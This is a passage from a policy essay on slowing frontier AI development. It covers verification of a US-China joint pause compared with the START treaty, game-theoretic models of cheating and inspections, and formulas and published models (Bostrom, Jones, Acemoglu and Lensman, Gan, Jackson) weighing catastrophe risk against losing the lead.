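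Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, told Semafor, "We’re not exactly de-growthers". The plan allows enormous economic growth, because models at the 2035 level could do a great deal of useful work given enough data centres to run them. Semafor's writer agrees that existing AI could drive years of growth even if development stopped today, but thinks the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders set aside politics and greed.

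That doubt is reasonable, and the timing is also a problem. An agreement in 2029 would come too late for the slowdown Amodei wants now. If AI speeds up its own development as quickly as he fears, the most dangerous period could arrive before the negotiations end.

### How could each side check the other?

A joint pause would need more than promises, because the country that cheated could gain a great deal. Under Plan A, as Gan describes it, checking would have four parts:

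1. Each country declares how much compute it has.
2. Inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres.
3. Companies train models only in audited data centres.
4. Research becomes transparent, so that each side can see what the other is working on.

Frontier training is easier to check than most kinds of research because it needs so much equipment. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses more than 100 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide from satellites or the local power company. Only a few factories in the world make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could compare the number of chips a country declares with the manufacturers' sales.

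The first count of chips would be the hardest. Researchers already disagree widely about how many chips Chinese companies rent abroad, and smuggled chips don't appear in reliable records. Foreign sales figures would not include Huawei's chips, which come from Chinese factories. If a country left a large group of chips out of its first declaration, inspectors might never know to look for them.

Inspectors would also have to check what the chips were doing, because a data centre that answers customers' questions can be used to train new models too. Small teams can find better training methods with modest compute, so a pause would be much better at preventing large training runs than at preventing new ideas, which a cheating country could save up and use later.

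Openness also carries security risks. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre might learn things worth stealing, and American inspectors in China would learn which sites to target in a war. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security.

### What START did

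The United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem in the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which they signed in 1991. It limited each side to 6,000 nuclear warheads, under agreed counting rules, on no more than 1,600 missiles and heavy bombers. They exchanged lists of their weapons and their locations, and told each other when they moved or destroyed them. Each side watched the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Inspectors visited bases at short notice, and some stayed permanently outside missile factories to check what came out.

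Declared compute, chip counts and data-centre inspections closely resemble much of this. Gan also draws a lesson from a 1989 American government assessment of START's verification, which separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether a violation matters, and responding in time.

AI makes the second and third tasks harder. A country with thousands of warheads could tolerate some cheating, because a few dozen hidden missiles would not let the other side win a war, and building enough to matter would take years. But a secret AI programme might change the balance within months. Missiles also have one purpose, whereas hospitals and banks run on the same chips that train frontier models. The START negotiators took nine years to reach agreement, from 1982 to 1991, while Plan A allows about three.

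### How long could a joint pause last?

Gan uses the same model to estimate both China's catch-up time and how long a joint pause could hold. In the simulation, if the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI, a 12-month joint pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%. China's participation hardly matters for the first year, since an American pause of the same length lowers the chance to 29%. But if America paused alone for longer, China would overtake it. A joint pause can continue, and it lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7% after 24 months and about 2% after 36.

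These benefits depend heavily on the danger ending when one country finishes. If both countries carry on until they finish, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

The difficulty is that each country would like the other to pause while it secretly carries on. Gan puts illustrative numbers on this temptation. A country values its own survival at 1 and control over the future at 4, and expects to have half of that control unless one side breaks away. A pause by both leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe, an advance by one 20%, and a race 40%. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each country's payoffs are then:

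| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Both countries do better by pausing together (2.5 each) than by racing (1.0 each). But each country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does, so without inspections both race.

Inspections can remove the incentive to cheat. If inspectors catch a cheating country in time, the other country restarts, and the cheating country ends up with 1.0 instead of 3.2. An honest country gets 2.5, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught reaches 32%. That threshold is low because a country that cheats risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7.

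Inspectors must discover cheating early enough for the other country to restart before the cheat overtakes it. At the beginning of the pause, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up, so inspectors would have a year to detect the cheating and could spend less on inspections. If the follower needed only six months, inspectors would have to work twice as hard for the same chance of success.

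The time shrinks because both countries keep installing chips during the pause. In Gan's example compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips to work with and catches up sooner, even though neither country's models have improved:

| When the follower starts to cheat | Time it needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12.0 months |
| Month 12 | 8.6 months |
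| Month 18 | 7.1 months |
| Month 24 | 5.7 months |

In the example, each country gains 1.5 from the agreement, so neither will spend more than that on inspections. At Gan's assumed price, spending 1.5 gives inspectors a 32% chance of catching a cheat within 6.9 months. The same chance of catching one sooner would cost more. The catch-up time falls to 6.9 months in month 19, and after that the inspections would cost more than each country gains from the agreement.

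### What would make it last longer, or fail sooner

The 19 months is sensitive to several of Gan's choices:

| Change to the example | Agreement holds until |
|---|---|
| No change | month 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | month 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | it never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart after a discovery | month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | month 10.9 |
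| Both countries do the same verified safety research | month 25.5 |
| Follower gets 61% of its initial progress from diffusion, not 81% | month 8.0 |
| Follower gets 41% of its initial progress from diffusion | month 2.5 |
| Follower gets no progress from diffusion | it never starts |

Cheaper inspections help most. Gan's pause is due to last 36 months, and after month 31.8 a side that cheated could not catch up before the restart. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement would therefore survive almost to its end. Governments could lower the cost by developing chip location checks and tamper-proof training records before they need them.

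The last three rows show that if American work accounts for only 40 to 60% of China's progress, rather than four-fifths, the agreement would last two and a half to eight months at the original inspection cost. By the same formula, halving that cost would extend it to between one and two years.

A five-year pause like Plan A's would need a further measure, such as a limit on chips. In the model, the time to respond to cheating shrinks only because compute grows, so it would stop shrinking if a country stopped adding chips. But the growth promised under Plan A would come partly from building more data centres to run existing models. The more data centres were built, the less time each side would have to respond.

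Export controls would slow China's own research, giving the United States longer to respond to a Chinese breakout. Slowing that research by a quarter adds about a month and a half to the catch-up time. But a weaker China would have less to gain from the agreement. If the leader would end up with 55% of control instead of half, the follower is more tempted to cheat, and the agreement ends in month 10.8. This gives some weight to Lizzi Lee's question about what China would get out of cooperating.

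Gan acknowledges that the example relies heavily on assumptions. No evidence supports the values it assigns to survival and control. The model calculates how long the United States would take to respond to Chinese cheating, but Gan sets China's response time to American cheating at 12 months. If China's response time also shrinks as compute grows, the agreement may end in month 12. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms, and it doesn't count the secrets they might learn as a drawback of inspections.

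A cautious government would also worry about how often cheating would go undetected. With a 32% chance of being caught, a country would not gain on average by cheating, but if it cheated anyway, it would succeed about two times in three. Even if both countries spent as much as they were willing to, inspectors would catch only about half of the cheats at the start of the pause. A government that wanted to be nearly certain of catching cheats would have to spend far more than the agreement is worth to it in this example.

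The game also treats being overtaken during the pause as a disaster, although in Gan's simulation a leader that stops for three years still finishes first. Cheating by the follower would therefore matter only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, such as for breaking into the other country's networks. Otherwise, the United States could accept much weaker inspections.

Whether the agreement holds also depends on how dangerous the race is. The example puts the danger of full-speed development at 40%, while Gan's simulation puts it at 80%. At 80%, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably end in catastrophe. The rival would know this, so the threat to restart would not deter it. The threat would become believable only after about six months of safety research had made a race less dangerous, and the agreement would then hold until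 month 10.4. At 25%, a pause prevents less harm, so neither country will pay much for inspections, and at the original price the agreement ends almost immediately.

The calculation shows that a joint pause could hold for a time if each government expects the other to comply. But racing remains a stable outcome too, because if each expects the other to cheat, both will advance, whatever they have signed. Washington and Beijing have so far agreed to a dialogue and an emergency channel.

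## When is slowing down worth the risk of losing the lead?

The US government has to choose its AI rules without knowing whether China would slow down too. A strict rule may lower the chance that a hurried developer causes a catastrophe but raise the chance that China takes the lead. Measuring both dangers in the same units lets policymakers estimate how bad a Chinese lead would have to be for a given rule to do more harm than good.

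### A simple rule

The comparison needs four quantities:

- *p* is the chance of an AI catastrophe, such as a loss of control that kills most people.
- *q* is the chance that the rival takes the lead.
- *v* is the harm of a rival's lead as a fraction of the harm of a catastrophe. If *v* is 0.5, a rival's lead is half as bad.
- *c* is the benefit that people lose with each month of delay, on the same scale.

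If the probabilities are small, slowing down by *d* months is worthwhile when:

fall in *p* > (rise in *q*) × *v* + *c* × *d*

In an example with invented numbers, a rule delays the leader by six months, lowers *p* from 10% to 7%, and raises *q* from 10% to 20%. Each month of delay does as much harm as a rise of 0.1 percentage points in *p*, so the delay offsets 0.6 points of the three-point fall and leaves a net gain of 2.4 points. The rival's chance of leading rises by ten points, so slowing down is worthwhile if *v* is below 0.24. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be a quarter as bad as a catastrophe should narrowly oppose this rule.

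Only a rule's effects on *p* and *q* count. A 20% chance of a Chinese lead is no argument against a rule if the chance would also be 20% without it. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China led suggests a *v* close to 1. At that value, a rule has to lower *p* by more than it raises *q* to be worth adopting, so even Bessent could accept a rule that barely changes *q*.

The formula understates the case for slowing down when a catastrophe is likely, because a rival's lead matters only if there is no catastrophe. Suppose a six-month delay cuts *p* from 75%, the figure in Gan's simulations, to 40%, while *q* rises from 10% to 50%. Under the formula, slowing down is worthwhile if *v* is below 0.86. Counting the harm from a rival's lead and from the delay only when there is no catastrophe raises that limit to 1.26, so slowing down would be worthwhile even if a rival's lead were as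 bad as a catastrophe.

### Changing one belief at a time

The next table starts from the first example, with *v* at 0.2. All the numbers are invented, and the last four columns are in percentage points of catastrophe risk.

| Case | Fall in *p* | Cost of the rival's better odds | Cost of delay | Net gain from slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| A safer rival (*v* = 0.1) | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | +1.4 |
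| A more dangerous rival (*v* = 0.5) | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0.6 | −2.6 |
| The rival slows too, so *q* rises only to 12% | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | +2.0 |
| The rule costs one month and is just as effective | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +2.6 |
| The rule costs one month and is a sixth as effective | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.1 |

If the rival slows too, the rule is worthwhile for any *v* up to 1, so people who disagree completely about China could still support it. The rival might slow down even without signing an agreement, because it would have fewer new American models to learn from.

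The last two rows show that a short delay isn't automatically better than a long one. If the safety gain, the rival's odds and the delay all shrink to a sixth, the limit on *v* stays at 0.24. A short delay is better if the first month brings the most safety, as a first round of testing might. It is also better if losing the first month of a lead raises *q* the least, and falling from six months ahead to five probably does raise it much less than falling from one month ahead to none.

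### What does a month of delay cost?

About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 0.06% of the world's population each month. If superintelligence would immediately prevent nearly all of those deaths, and a catastrophe would kill everyone, then *c* is about 0.06%. The 0.1% in the example is therefore near the top of the range for someone who counts only deaths. AI that only speeds up drug research would give a much lower *c*, since new medicines still need trials and factories.

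The daily death toll is central to Bostrom's argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about superintelligence, compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that people alive today have 40 more years on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and give them about 1,400. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

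The choice is rarely now or never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. The best moment comes when one more month of research would save fewer lives than the month's ordinary deaths cost. These are some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
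|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is usually pointless if research is very slow, and it need not last long if research is very fast. Bostrom advises developing the technology quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before using it fully, because researchers will learn most once they can study the finished system.

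These calculations do not account for a rival, and many of the waits in the table are longer than any estimate of the American lead. Late pauses also worked badly in Gan's simulation when China kept racing. Bostrom discusses competition separately. He finds it relatively attractive for a leader to use its own lead for safety work, because such a pause needs no new bureaucracy and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that today's leaders have only a small lead.

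Bostrom's results also depend on counting only people alive now. He acknowledges that his own 2003 work showed that very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only living people is correct.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for "AI accelerationism", a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom calculates that older people have more to gain from speed than younger ones. Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he is 65, is therefore rejecting a gamble that is supposed to favour him. His objection exposes a weakness in averages. They can favour a small chance of living for 1,400 years over a large chance of dying soon, a bet many people would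 refuse.

### How much risk is economic growth worth?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) studies a similar gamble in which the main prize is money. In its first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it brings a 1% chance of human extinction. Jones, a Stanford economist, estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. A 1% risk is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should use the AI. If the risk is 2%, the equivalent loss is 12%, and they should stop at once.

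As people get richer, extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point they should stop using the AI even if the risk remains 1%. The right time to stop depends on how quickly extra goods lose value. Under one standard assumption, people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra goods lose value faster, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk.

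Longer lives justify taking much more risk than greater wealth does. In a second model, Jones considers a single gamble that brings 10% growth if it succeeds. With the more cautious assumptions about wealth, people should accept only about a 2 to 5% risk of extinction. If the same AI also halves the death rate, they should accept 26 to 29%. An early death is equally bad for a person whether the cause is cancer or AI, so longer lives can compensate for the risk of extinction in a way that more goods cannot.

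Gains in investment and productivity therefore justify much less risk from moving fast than curing diseases does. Jones chose the 1% and 2% risks for illustration, and he leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. The many people who think extinction is worse should accept less risk than he calculates.

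### Waiting to find out

Delay can also be valuable because people learn while they wait. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider a new technology that may turn out to have terrible uses. If it does, some industries that have adopted it cannot switch back. Because each year without a disaster is a reason for more confidence, they conclude that society should adopt the technology gradually, starting where it could do the least harm.

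In their example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8%. The best plan takes about 40 years to bring the technology into every industry, or almost 60 if the technology improves faster, because a more powerful technology does more damage when people misuse it. If that damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster improvement shortens the plan instead.

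In this model, companies adopt AI too fast because they bear only part of the damage it causes. The remedies are taxes that vary by industry or a temporary ban in the riskiest industries. Because the model is about how fast an economy uses AI, it supports rules on use more directly than limits on frontier development.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model leaves out foreign competition, so a country that waits can't be overtaken. They argue for caution because a disaster can do permanent damage, while delay only postpones the benefits. Someone who expects recursive self-improvement to make a Chinese lead permanent can use the same reasoning to argue for speed. By that reasoning, slowing down is worth the risk only if a lost lead is easier to recover from than a catastrophe.

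### When delay makes things more dangerous

The chance *p* has to include a catastrophe caused by anyone, including the rival. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the danger is 10% at full speed and 7% after a slowdown as long as the leader stays ahead, but 15% whenever the rival leads. With the same changes in *q* as before, the total danger falls from 10.5% to 8.6%, a drop of 1.9 points instead of three, and the limit on *v* drops from 0.24 to 0.13. If a rival's lead brought more than a 28% chance of catastrophe, a slowdown would fail this rule even if the lead did no other harm.

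Delay can also add danger at home. Gan separates the danger of using a model, which grows with every month of use, from the danger of each step to a stronger one. Slowing down gives researchers more time to prepare for the next step, but it also prolongs the use of models that are already risky. In Gan's example, a month of safety research at the usual effort cuts all later danger by about 8%. If the later danger totals 20 points, an extra month removes about 1.6 points. That lowers the total danger if present models add half a point each month, but not if they add two.

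The value of a delay depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a government could promise both to cap the monthly danger at around 1% and to delay no advance by more than 12 months. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous without new protection, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with all of a company's compute, so the research takes about 17 months. The company has 30 months, 18 of normal development and 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can keep both promises.

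Gan proposes that companies do the safety research first and then follow their original development plan. Compute quadruples in a year in the scenario, so a company that starts a year late can follow that plan with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and spend the rest on safety. One version cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the version with the smallest loss to customers has a first stage of seven and a half months, and they lose about 4%.

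### Safety without delay

Some rules reduce *p* while leaving *q* and *d* almost unchanged, and those are worth adopting at any value of *v*. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) look for measures that would be useful even if automated research proves harmless, and that would not put careful companies or countries at a disadvantage. Their 23 proposals include better defences against engineered diseases and a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what its chips are doing. Several others are meant to extend the American lead.

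Governments could also hold companies liable for harm they cause. The economist Joshua Gans finds that liability often works better than restrictions imposed in advance. But it isn't enough on its own, because no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

Jackson (2026) goes further in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, arguing that managing risk can help a country win. Jackson, a researcher at RAND, expects accidents to become a normal part of life with AI, as they are with other complex technologies. So he sees developing advanced AI as a sprint followed by a marathon, in which countries accumulate both benefits and accident costs. In his illustration, a country that comes second in the sprint but has 5% lower accident costs eventually overtakes the winner.

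How soon the second country catches up depends on how much harm accidents do. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and the second country starts two years late. If accidents do 90 a year of harm to the winner and 85.5 to the second country, the second country catches up after about six and a half years. If the figures are 20 and 19, it needs 162 years. Jackson's argument is therefore strong if AI does almost as much harm as good, but weak if accidents stay rare and minor. It also assumes that the winner cannot use its early lead to shut others out. He mostly recommends that governments, firms and infrastructure operators prepare for accidents, and little of that would slow a frontier developer.

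### When every number is a guess

Nobody knows *p*, *q*, *v* or *c*, and small changes in a guess can reverse the answer. Suppose the six-month rule could lower *p* by one to five points and raise *q* by two to 20. The limit on *v* then lies between 0.02 and 2.2, so the formula could support almost any opinion about China. The formula is more useful for finding out what two people disagree about. If both put *v* at 0.3 and still disagree about the rule, they should be arguing about catch-up time or safety research, not the Chinese government.

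Uncertainty also favours rules that a government can adjust as it learns. *Radical Optionality* points out that governments that act too early may stifle innovation, while those that act too late may be unable to govern the technology, and it recommends building regulatory capacity now. Safety tests can guide these adjustments. In one of Bostrom's models, they improve the outcome even though they can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one, because developers launch early when a system keeps passing and wait when it keeps failing. A law could likewise start a delay only when a model fails a test. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results, which is hardest when a rival is close behind.
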